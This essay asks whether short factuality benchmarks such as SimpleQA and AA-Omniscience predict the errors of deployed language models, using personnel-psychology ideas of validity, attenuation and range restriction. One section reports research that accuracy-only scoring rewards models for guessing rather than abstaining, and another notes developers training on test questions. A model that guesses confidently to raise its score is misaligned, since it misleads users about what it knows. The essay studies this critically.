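# Do short factuality tests predict the errors of deployed AI systems?

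## What short factuality tests measure and what deployed systems do

Short factuality tests measure how often large language models get facts right by asking them brief questions, each with one checkable answer. A typical question asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010, or on what day a Carrie Underwood album went gold. In most of these tests, the model has no search engine or documents, so it must answer from what it retained from its training text. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination and the share of such answers a hallucination rate, though the denominator varies between tests.

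Developers publish scores on short factuality tests when they release a model, and readers often take them as a measure of how far they can trust the product built on it. But people use the product for rather different tasks, such as drafting reports, looking things up on the web and working through files. Employers make a similar inference when they test job applicants. Personnel psychologists, who have spent a century checking whether such tests work, use the term "criterion" for the outcome a test should predict. Here the criterion is factual errors in deployment, meaning errors in the product as people actually use it. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who designed the best-known short test, wrote in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that whether accuracy in short answers goes along with accuracy in long ones "remains an open research question".

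### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, a short factuality test that OpenAI released in late October 2024, has 4,326 questions. Paid annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, browsed the web and wrote each question, its answer and a link to a supporting page. Each question had to have only one correct answer, and that answer could not change over time. For example, a trainer could not ask where the Obamas met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm could be correct, but had to ask in which city they met. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

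As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the agreed answer 94.4% of the time. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 mismatches by hand. Fifteen were mistakes by the automatic grader and thirteen were mistakes by the third trainer. The other 28 came from faults in the questions, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradict each other. From this, Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the test's questions are faulty.

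The trainers also selected for difficulty. While writing a question, a trainer saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could continue with the question only if at least one answer was wrong. This keeps the test from being too easy to be useful, but it also means that the test consists of questions that 2024 models tended to get wrong, rather than a sample of what people ask chatbots.

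A language model grades each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. An answer is "correct" if it contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, and "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge. It is "not attempted" if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, as with "I don't know". One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is "incorrect". Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the grader on two.

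In the first scores, now outdated, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and declined 1.0%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and declined 35.0%. The headline metric was an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The two models' F-scores were close, at 38.4 and 35.0, although GPT-4o gave far more wrong answers.

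A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions. The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities alone. They allowed one question per source page, removed near-duplicates, and dropped questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their content. They then balanced topics and answer types, and corrected or removed items with conflicting sources. They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range, so an answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers now counts as right when the reference answer is 8,282. These changes made the test easier, so they also removed questions that every leading model they checked could answer. Average scores hardly changed, but some models' scores did. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, and o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, gained 2.9.

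In September 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the cleaned test with an F-score of 55.6, and Claude Opus 4 came seventh with 28.3. But Gemini gave false answers more than two and a half times as often as Claude. Gemini attempted 98.9% of the questions, and its answers were right on 55.3% of all questions and wrong on 43.6%. Claude attempted only 35.5%, and its answers were right on 19.2% of all questions and wrong on 16.3%.

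### AA-Omniscience and its denominator

Scores for the models of 2026 are easier to find on AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences, meant to be answerable only by an expert. An automated agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered them. The model under test gets no tools and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The grades are the same as SimpleQA's, plus "partially correct" for an answer such as 25 when the reference is 24.8.

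Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partially correct, i for incorrect and a for abstentions (cases where the model declines to answer). The test then yields three numbers:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It therefore measures the model's tendency to guess, not how often it is wrong overall. Multiplying the rate by one minus the accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

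OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reported that the model had an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model at the time, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rate covers only the 43% of questions that the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions (0.86 × 0.43 = 0.37). That is still a lot, since the model was allowed to decline to answer.

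The rate can also make a model look better than it is, because declining to answer almost every question is enough to get a very low one. In September 2026, the lowest rate on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The index has a similar weakness, as Jackson and colleagues admit. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

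The best index on this test was 4.8 at its launch in November 2025, but by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the original questions. In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. On this revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46. Since the index is the share right minus the share wrong, Fable answered 22% of the questions wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable therefore gave over four times as many wrong answers as Gemini, despite its higher accuracy.

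### Why accuracy and error are separate scores

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a starker example of the same point, comparing two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24% of the questions, wrong on 75%, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 52%. Anyone choosing by accuracy would take o4-mini, which makes nearly three times as many errors. The table gives the results for both models and GPT-5.5 under each denominator.

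| Model and test | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 37–39% | 86% |

GPT-5.5 has a range because its number of partially correct answers is unknown. The two tests use different questions, so the rows don't directly compare the models. But depending only on which column is used, GPT-5.5 can look more careful than gpt-5-thinking-mini or much less careful.

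Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers release models that guess because of how most benchmarks are scored. They compare the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose Model A signals uncertainty whenever it is unsure and never states a falsehood, and Model B is similar but always guesses when unsure. B will outscore A, because a guess with any chance of being right is worth more than a blank. A guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and over thousands of such questions the correct guesses add up.

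They propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks so that guessing is no longer rewarded. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and abstaining scores zero. If a model is right with probability q, its expected score from answering is q − k(1 − q), so answering raises its expected score only when q is greater than k / (1 + k). The AA-Omniscience index sets k at 1, so a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. With k at 9, a value that Wei and colleagues discuss, the threshold is 90%. The right k depends on how much harm a false answer does, which is greater in a hospital than in a pub quiz.

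Kalai and colleagues attribute errors to training as well as scoring. They show that a model which has only learned to imitate text should make errors on facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain in those cases, but they claim that accuracy-only benchmarks give developers an incentive to train it to guess instead. OpenAI's two models are consistent with this claim but don't prove it, because they differ in much besides their readiness to guess. The two models' results still show that accuracy can fall slightly while errors drop by two thirds, so accuracy alone does not reliably predict error rates.

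### Long answers, retrieval and tools

In a short factuality test, a model only has to recall one fact or decline to answer. Deployed systems do more, and each common type of deployment adds its own kinds of error.

When a model writes a long answer, it may make dozens of factual claims, and it chooses most of them itself. It can therefore leave out what it does not know, whereas a SimpleQA question requires one obscure detail. But a longer answer also has more chances to contain an error. If 2% of a model's claims are false and errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.98³⁰). Real errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but the claim-level and response-level error rates differ enough that a report needs to state which one it gives.

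A retrieval-augmented system fetches documents, from the web or a company's files, and writes its answer from them. Retrieval removes most of the difficulty of SimpleQA-style questions. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score nearly perfectly on their test, and they advise using it only to measure stored knowledge. Testers have nonetheless put SimpleQA's questions to Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries in its search results. With retrieval, the system also has to form a query, pick a source and report its contents faithfully. An answer is called grounded if the source supports it, though it can still be false if the source is wrong.

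Stored knowledge may still matter when a system can search. Artificial Analysis' launch note, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a user who asks about MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that does not know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and read the wrong pages. The example shows that this error is possible but not how often it occurs. If such cases are common, a closed-book score should provide some information about a system with search.

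A model that uses tools works as an agent over many steps, running code and opening files to produce a finished piece of work. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of such agents, Harvey LAB-AA, in which they read case files and produce legal memos, deposition summaries and similar documents for 120 tasks. One model lists suspected false assertions in each document, and a second tries to rebut each suspicion. They check for contradictions of the case files, content attributed to a file that does not contain it, and specific claims about the matter with no basis in the record. A single material error of this kind reduces the task's headline score to zero. None of these errors is a failure to remember a fact about the world. The check ignores citations to statutes and case law, where the work would most resemble answering SimpleQA questions.

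### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that a test predicts errors in deployment can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that models that do better on the test also make fewer errors in use. This requires only that the test put the models in about the right order, even if the scores don't resemble the real error rates. But the order depends on the subject. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude 4.1 Opus was the most reliable model in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so Jackson and colleagues advise choosing a model by its intended use.

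Telling whether a new version is better than the old one is harder, because successive versions tend to have similar scores. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 had a higher F-score than its predecessor o3 (52.3 against 51.9) but a lower accuracy (50.9% against 51.6%). With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone gives each accuracy a margin of about three points either way, so the test cannot show which model is more accurate. A larger gain can be ambiguous too. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 14 points on AA-Omniscience, but The Decoder attributed most of that to better recall, with only modest gains on hallucination. A user who mainly asks about things both versions know would notice little difference.

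Short factuality tests almost certainly can't give a deployed system's actual error rate, which is the most demanding kind of prediction, because researchers select the questions for difficulty. A model that gets 37% of the test wrong should not be expected to get about 37% wrong at work. SimpleQA's trainers kept only questions that at least one model answer had got wrong, and AA-Omniscience's agent also filtered for difficulty. Even the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a Google benchmark that began with questions reflecting the interests of many users, kept only those that models still found hard. A model's error rate on the remaining questions should be higher than its rate on the questions those users asked, but you can't tell from the score alone how much higher.

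## How personnel psychology checks whether a test predicts performance

A hiring test is useful if people with higher scores tend to do the job better. Employers don't expect the score to equal any measure of job performance, so someone who gets 70% on an aptitude test will not necessarily do 70% of the work correctly. The standard check is to give a group of people the test, measure how well they do the job, and calculate the correlation between test scores and job performance. Psychologists call this correlation the test's validity coefficient, and this kind of evidence criterion-related validity. A coefficient of 1 would mean that performance rises with test scores along an exact straight line. A coefficient of 0 would mean that the two have no linear relationship, and a negative one would mean that people with higher scores tend to do worse.

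The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991), part of a study of American military jobs, illustrates this with 400 hypothetical people:

| Test score | Unacceptable | Adequate | Above average | Superior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 47 | 40 | 11 | 2 | 100 |
| Middle | 16 | 144 | 24 | 16 | 200 |
| High | 2 | 53 | 30 | 15 | 100 |

The validity coefficient here is 0.40, which would not be unusual in practice. High scorers do much better as a group, with 45% above average or superior, compared with 13% of low scorers. But two high scorers are unacceptable workers, and two low scorers are superior.

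### What a coefficient means for a choice between two candidates

Suppose an employer has two applicants and hires the one with the higher test score. With a worthless test, the employer would pick the better worker half the time. If test scores and job performance follow a joint normal distribution, the chance of picking the better worker is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the validity coefficient. A coefficient of 0.3 gives 60%, and a coefficient of 0.5 gives 67%. Even at 0.8, which hiring tests rarely reach, the employer would pick the worse worker one time in five.

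These odds are averages over all pairs of applicants, and they improve as the gap between the two scores grows. With a coefficient of 0.5, the higher scorer is the better worker 79% of the time if the scores differ by two standard deviations, but only 58% of the time if they differ by half a standard deviation. If short factuality tests had a validity of 0.5, they would therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing between a leading model and a much weaker one, but little help in choosing between two neighbouring versions.

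### Predictive and concurrent designs

In a predictive design, researchers record test scores first and measure performance later. In a concurrent design, they test people who already have the job and measure their performance at about the same time. *Employment Psychology*, an early textbook, accepts both methods but favors testing people when they are hired. The firm's training may affect current workers' test scores, whereas new workers resemble the applicants who will take the test in future. Ability also varies more among applicants than among established staff, which tends to raise the correlation between test scores and performance.

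A concurrent study is quicker, but it can't show how long a prediction lasts. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, describe a study by Deadrick and Madigan that followed sewing machine operators week by week. The operators' performance in the first month correlated more strongly with performance in the second month than with performance in the fifth. So even in a routine job, people's rank order shifts, and performance is harder to predict further ahead.

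For a language model, a predictive study would record the test score at release and count errors over the following months. Even if the model stays the same during that time, its search tools, instructions and users' questions can change. In a concurrent study, researchers already know the results from deployment when they choose which test to report, so they can pick one that fits those results.

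### The criterion problem

All of this depends on a good measure of job performance. In *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, Gottfredson (1991) calls this "criterion problem" one of the most important and difficult in personnel research. The psychologist Robert Thorndike called the complete final goal of selection the "ultimate criterion", which nobody can measure directly. For a chatbot, it might be all the false statements that users read, weighted by the harm they do. Researchers have to use a partial measure instead, such as a fact-checker's verdicts on a sample of answers.

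A criterion measure is deficient if it misses part of the job. *Employment Psychology* describes a study in which Wechsler gave tests to taxi drivers. One test predicted how many accidents a driver would have, and another predicted the driver's wages. If Wechsler had measured only accidents or only wages, he would have missed what one of the tests could predict. Similarly, a fact-checker who looks up claims on the web may miss cases where a model misreports the contents of a user's file.

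A measure is contaminated if it reflects something that isn't part of the job. The National Research Council gives the example of examiners whose ratings of a practical task are influenced by the person's race, gender or appearance. Contamination is most harmful when the irrelevant factor also affects the test. Grades in military training came largely from written exams, so verbal ability could raise both a recruit's aptitude score and the grade it was supposed to predict. Similarly, if researchers used GPT-5, which wrote AA-Omniscience's questions, to check claims in deployment as well, a bias towards similar models could raise those models' scores on both measures and inflate the correlation between them.

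A poor measure of job performance can also hide a test's relationship to performance. Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, describes three tests for sewing machine operators that closely imitated the steps of making a shirt. A researcher named Inskeep found correlations of −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08 between the tests and the operators' piece-rate earnings. Smith finds this surprising, because the tests were almost identical to parts of the job, and suspects the earnings figures, though the correlations alone can't show whether those or the tests were at fault.

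A validity coefficient can also be high because the criterion is too much like the test. Smith reports a review by Robertson and Kandola of tests in which people decide what to do in a work situation. These tests had a median validity of 0.28 against criteria such as job performance, but 0.75 against performance in an assessment centre, which is itself a set of job-like exercises. Robertson and Kandola warned that a figure like the higher one is closer to a measure of reliability, because it compares one test with another and does not show how either relates to the job. A correlation between SimpleQA and another set of questions has the same limitation.

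### Unreliability and the attenuation formula

Reliability is the consistency of a measure. More exactly, it is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences rather than chance, so it runs from 0 to 1. As DeGeest and Schmidt (2011) explain, the main effect of measurement error is to make relationships look weaker than they are. Psychologists call this attenuation, and its size follows from a formula:

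observed r = true r × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

Suppose the true correlation between models' test scores and their accuracy in deployment is 0.6. The test is long and the models differ a lot, so its reliability is 0.98. To measure accuracy in deployment, fact-checkers read 100 answers from each model. On average, 5% of the answers contain an error, and the models' true error rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points (a variance of 4). Chance in which answers are sampled adds a variance of about 4.75 (5 × 95 / 100). The reliability of the criterion, measured accuracy in deployment, is therefore 4 / (4 + 4.75), or 0.46, and the observed correlation should be about 0.6 × √(0.98 × 0.46) = 0.40.

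The correlation of 0.40 understates how well the test predicts the criterion. If the fact-checkers read 1,000 answers per model, the criterion's reliability would rise to 0.89 and the expected correlation to 0.56. Adding questions to the test would barely raise the correlation, because nearly all of the noise is in the criterion.

The National Research Council's figures for Marine Corps riflemen show that unreliable measurement explains some low correlations better than others. A general aptitude score correlated 0.51 with performance in land navigation but only 0.18 with handling a squad automatic weapon. When riflemen repeated the tasks, reliability was 0.73 for navigation and 0.20 for the weapon. The formula divides each correlation by the square root of the task's reliability, which gives 0.60 and 0.40, so noise accounts for about two fifths of the gap. Aptitude correlated 0.13 with live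 rifle fire, which had a reliability of 0.45. The correction raises that correlation only to 0.19, so the aptitude test probably has little to do with shooting.

A correlation corrected for measurement error estimates what researchers would find with perfect measurements. The correction does not make decisions more accurate, because people still have to base them on the actual test. The formula also assumes that errors in the test are independent of errors in the criterion. If a biased checker affects both, the observed correlation can be too high, and the correction will inflate it further.

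### Typical and maximum performance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of what people can do at their best from tests of what they ordinarily do. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied this distinction to job performance in a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items a cashier scanned and the number of cancelled entries per shift, and maximum performance by the cashier's speed and accuracy in several timed sessions. Cascio and Aguinis report that typical and maximum performance correlated "only slightly".

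Later work found a stronger, but still far from perfect, relationship between typical and maximum performance. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled the available studies and estimated a correlation of 0.42. The correlation may fall short of 1 partly because of how researchers measured performance. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, point out that most field studies had measured maximum performance in a different situation, at a different time or on a different skill than typical performance.

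The usual explanation for the gap is motivation. In a maximum-performance situation, people know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the task is short enough to stay focused. Everyone therefore tries hard, and the remaining differences mostly reflect ability. Klehe and Anderson tested this in *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007) with 138 people who spent an hour and a half looking up prices on the websites of two hardware retailers. People put in more effort under maximum conditions than under typical ones, and their results depended more on knowledge and skill and less on effort. Klehe and Latham similarly found that, among MBA students working in teams, ability predicted both typical and maximum performance, while motivation predicted only typical performance.

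Hiring tests mostly measure how people perform at their best, while supervisors judge their typical work over months. Cascio and Aguinis suggest that this mismatch may help explain why psychologists have had trouble getting validity coefficients above about 0.50.

A short factuality test looks much like a maximum-performance test. Each question is brief and self-contained, the instructions can state exactly how answers will be scored, and developers can choose the settings that give the best results, such as more computation per answer. A product may run with cheaper settings, and its users rarely say how much they mind a wrong answer. A model that abstains on AA-Omniscience, where the instructions favour admitting ignorance, may well guess when a user asks a question without such instructions.

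The cashier study gives no reason to expect the same correlation for language models, which do not get bored as cashiers do. A product that can search the web also works under better conditions than a model taking a closed-book test. Cronbach's distinction seems most useful for separating a test's accuracy score, which mainly reflects what the model can recall, from its abstention rate, which reflects what the model does when it can't. The abstention rate may be a less stable guide to behaviour in use, because instructions and product settings can probably change it much more easily than accuracy.

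### From applicants to models

The terms of personnel psychology translate to language models as follows:

| Hiring | Language models |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Model, with its settings |
| Selection test | Short factuality test |
| Job | Deployment |
| Supervisor's rating | Fact-checker's verdict |
| Validity coefficient | Correlation, across models, between test scores and accuracy in deployment |

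There are fewer AI models to study than workers. With 400 independent workers, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.48. With 20 independent models, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.72, which is compatible with both a worthless test and an excellent one.

Models aren't independent either. Many are versions or smaller copies of each other, and models from one developer tend to share training text and methods. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, studied 20 models from only seven families. If each family counted as a single case, a coefficient of 0.40 would have an interval from −0.51 to 0.89. The correct width is between that of this interval and that of the interval for 20 independent models, depending on how similar the models within each family are.

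Applicants usually take a hiring test once, but a developer can run a benchmark on many trial versions of a model and release the one that scores highest. Part of that version's lead will be luck. If 20 versions were equally good and their chance errors were independent, the best score on a 1,000-question test would overstate that version's true accuracy by about three percentage points.

Developers can also train a model on the test's questions, on purpose or by accident, much as an applicant might get hold of the answer key. This makes the test a worse predictor when some models gain more than others, because differences in scores then reflect exposure to the test as well as knowledge, and only the knowledge helps users who ask about something else. If every model gained the same number of points, the validity coefficient would not change, because adding a constant to every score does not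 affect a correlation.

In one respect, models are easier to study than job applicants, because researchers can give them any number of tests with little effort. They can put the same questions to every model in several formats, or repeat a test to measure its reliability directly. Checking enough answers from real use takes more work.

### Across models and across questions

A correlation across models uses one data point per model to compare overall test scores with overall records in use, so it is relevant to choosing a model. A correlation across questions is calculated for a single model, with one data point per question. It shows whether the questions the model gets right in one setting are the ones it gets right in another, which is relevant to deciding which of its answers to trust.

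Either correlation can be high while the other is low. Suppose that Model A is right on 90% of a set of questions in both short and long answers, Model B on 75% and Model C on 60%, but that each model's errors fall on unrelated questions in the two formats. The correlation across models is then perfect, but Model A's wrong short answers don't help predict which questions its long answers will get wrong. Suppose instead that three models all answer questions about famous facts correctly and miss those about obscure ones, in both formats. Each model then has a strong correlation across questions, but their total scores are nearly equal, so the test can't help anyone choose among them.

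Cacioli's study contains examples of this difference, though it concerns models' confidence rather than a short factuality test. The 20 models each answered 524 items and indicated whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. A model's overall accuracy did not show how well its confidence matched its correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 94.3% of the items, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 92.7%. But Sonnet's accuracy rose to 98.7% when Cacioli kept only the 30% of its answers in which it was most confident, while Gemini's confidence had practically no correlation with whether it was right. DeepSeek-R1 got 85.3% right overall but only 11.3% in the tenth of its answers where it was most confident.

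The study's main purpose was to validate a screen that sorts models by whether their stated confidence is usable. The criterion was how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The 14 models that passed the screen averaged 0.62, and the three that failed averaged 0.36, or 0.52 without DeepSeek-R1. Cacioli calls this a concurrent validation and lists its weaknesses. The screen and the criterion use the same data and measure closely related things, which is the problem Robertson and Kandola warned about. When Cacioli ran the screen on half the items and measured the criterion on the other half, the difference between the groups shrank by more than a third but did not disappear.

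The study's 10,480 observations may be enough to study individual answers, but the sample for judging which models to trust is only 20 models from seven families. Adding more items would not enlarge that sample.

### Validity evidence in AI benchmarks

Few benchmark developers report anything close to a validity coefficient. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A group of 29 experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, how its tasks were chosen and scored, and what conclusions were drawn.

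Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures what its name suggests, and even an argument that the tasks resemble real work could count. 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. This is the closest evidence in the review to criterion-related validity, though these comparisons didn't have to measure performance in deployment. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so in most of the articles a reader couldn't tell whether a difference between two models was real or due to chance.

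Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or taking whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of mathematics problems from an exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will handle larger ones. The percentages are somewhat uncertain, because two reviewers who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But even with a sizeable error, statistical testing and realistic comparisons would still be in the minority.

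Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should start with a theory of what they want to measure. A nomological network, which Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955, describes the expected relations between a trait, other traits and observable results. Researchers write down these relations before they build the test and then check whether the scores fit. For factual recall, they might expect scores to correlate strongly with accuracy in long answers on the same subjects, less strongly with accuracy when the model can search, and hardly at all with how faithfully the model summarizes a document that the user supplies. If recall scores predicted all three equally well, the test would probably be measuring something broader, such as how advanced a model is in general.

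Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the trait exists and causes the scores, which is hard to establish for something like reasoning in a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score, but Freiesleben thinks this leaves the trait too vague. Borsboom has objected that few terms in psychology have a clear enough place in a nomological network to be defined by it. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are thin partly because it is hard to give the same people many tests, which is much easier with models.

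The case for a network is strongest for broad abilities such as reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. The share of false claims in a product's answers is closer to what Kane calls an observable attribute, and researchers can estimate it by sampling and checking answers. Someone who only wants to know whether SimpleQA predicts errors in one product needs enough models and a good criterion, but not a theory of factuality. A theory is more useful when the product is new and nobody has counted its errors, because it gives a reason to expect that the test will or won't work there.

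## Range restriction and the dispute over correcting for it

Suppose a firm tests all its applicants, and the test has a validity coefficient of 0.50 among them. The firm hires the top tenth and later compares their test scores with their job performance. If scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation among the people hired will be only about 0.23. The correlation falls, even though the test is as good as before, because everyone hired has a high score. Their scores therefore differ little, while effort, luck and everything else that affects performance vary about as much as they did among the applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction.

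Comparisons of leading language models also restrict the range of scores, because they rarely include models that score poorly. A low correlation between test scores and errors in deployment among these models is therefore weak evidence that the test is useless.

### Thorndike's correction

If the firm knows how much its hiring narrowed the range of scores, it can estimate the correlation among all applicants. The usual formula is known as Case 2, after its place in Robert Thorndike's 1949 book on personnel selection:

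R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the restricted group and R is the estimate for the full group. U is the standard deviation of test scores in the full group divided by their standard deviation in the restricted group.

The formula follows from assuming that selection changes neither the line relating performance to test scores nor the scatter around it. In the restricted group, the ratio of explained to unexplained variance in performance is r² / (1 − r²). In the full group, the standard deviation of test scores is U times as large, so the explained variance is U² times as large, while the unexplained variance is the same. This gives R² / (1 − R²) = U² × r² / (1 − r²), and solving for R gives the Case 2 formula.

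For example, if r is 0.30 and the full group's scores are twice as spread out, R is 0.60 / √1.27, or about 0.53. The formula also works in reverse. If the correlation in the full group is 0.80 and selection halves the spread, U is 0.5 and the correlation falls to 0.40 / √0.52, or about 0.55.

The correction assumes that the relationship between scores and performance is linear, with equal scatter at every score. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) notes that correlations are sensitive to both conditions and that selection can make the problem worse. For example, if performance levels off at high scores, a firm that hires only high scorers sees just the flat part of the curve, and the corrected correlation will be too low. The correction also requires knowing the spread of scores in the full group, which means deciding what counts as the full group.

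### Direct and indirect restriction

Case 2 is meant for direct restriction, where the firm selects people solely on the test. Le and Schmidt (2006) describe it as by far the most widely used correction, although direct restriction is rare. Firms usually select on something else, such as an interview, or on a combination of things. This restricts test scores indirectly, to the extent that they correlate with whatever the firm used.

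Let x be the test, y job performance and z the basis for hiring. Let k be the proportion by which hiring reduces the variance of z. Then, writing r for correlations among all applicants:

- spread of x after hiring, as a share of its spread before = √(1 − k r_zx²)
- correlation of x and y after hiring = (r_xy − k r_zx r_zy) / √((1 − k r_zx²)(1 − k r_zy²))

Suppose the firm had instead hired the top tenth of applicants by interview, which makes k about 0.83. Interview scores, test scores and performance all correlate 0.5 with one another. The spread of test scores then falls by only 11%, but the test's correlation with performance falls from 0.50 to 0.37. If the interview had correlated only 0.2 with performance, the test's correlation would have fallen only to 0.48. The loss depends partly on how well the interview predicted performance, which we can't infer from the spread of test scores.

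### Did psychologists overcorrect?

For decades, psychologists pooled validity studies and corrected the average for range restriction. Most studies did not report how restricted their samples were, so researchers took the average restriction from those that did and applied it to every study. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that this often overcorrected substantially.

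Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain the error in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Measuring restriction requires applicants' scores, so the figures come from predictive studies, in which the firm tested applicants. Restriction can be severe in these studies if the firm also used the test to hire. But about 80% of the pooled studies were concurrent. They tested existing workers, whom the firm had almost always hired on some other basis, so restriction on the test was probably small. Applying the predictive studies' correction to the concurrent studies makes the test look better than it is.

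The revised estimates, next to those in a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, are:

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, now rank first, and cognitive ability is no longer treated as the main predictor. Some of these changes come from newer data rather than the change in method. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports a still lower estimate for cognitive ability, 0.22, for studies from this century.

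Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound basis for estimating range restriction, because they judged it better to underestimate validity than to overstate it. SIOP, the field's American professional society, summarized this as "when in doubt, don't correct". Critics replied that making no correction amounts to assuming there is no range restriction (U = 1).

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objects that employers select for ability even when they give no ability test, because they ask for degrees and hold interviews, both of which are related to ability. People also tend to end up in jobs that suit their abilities. Workers in any one job would therefore vary less in ability than the people who might apply for it. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, add that the amount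 of restriction differs between kinds of test, which a blanket policy would ignore. Workers' scores typically spread about 90% as widely as applicants' on personality tests, but only 70-odd percent as widely on cognitive ability tests.

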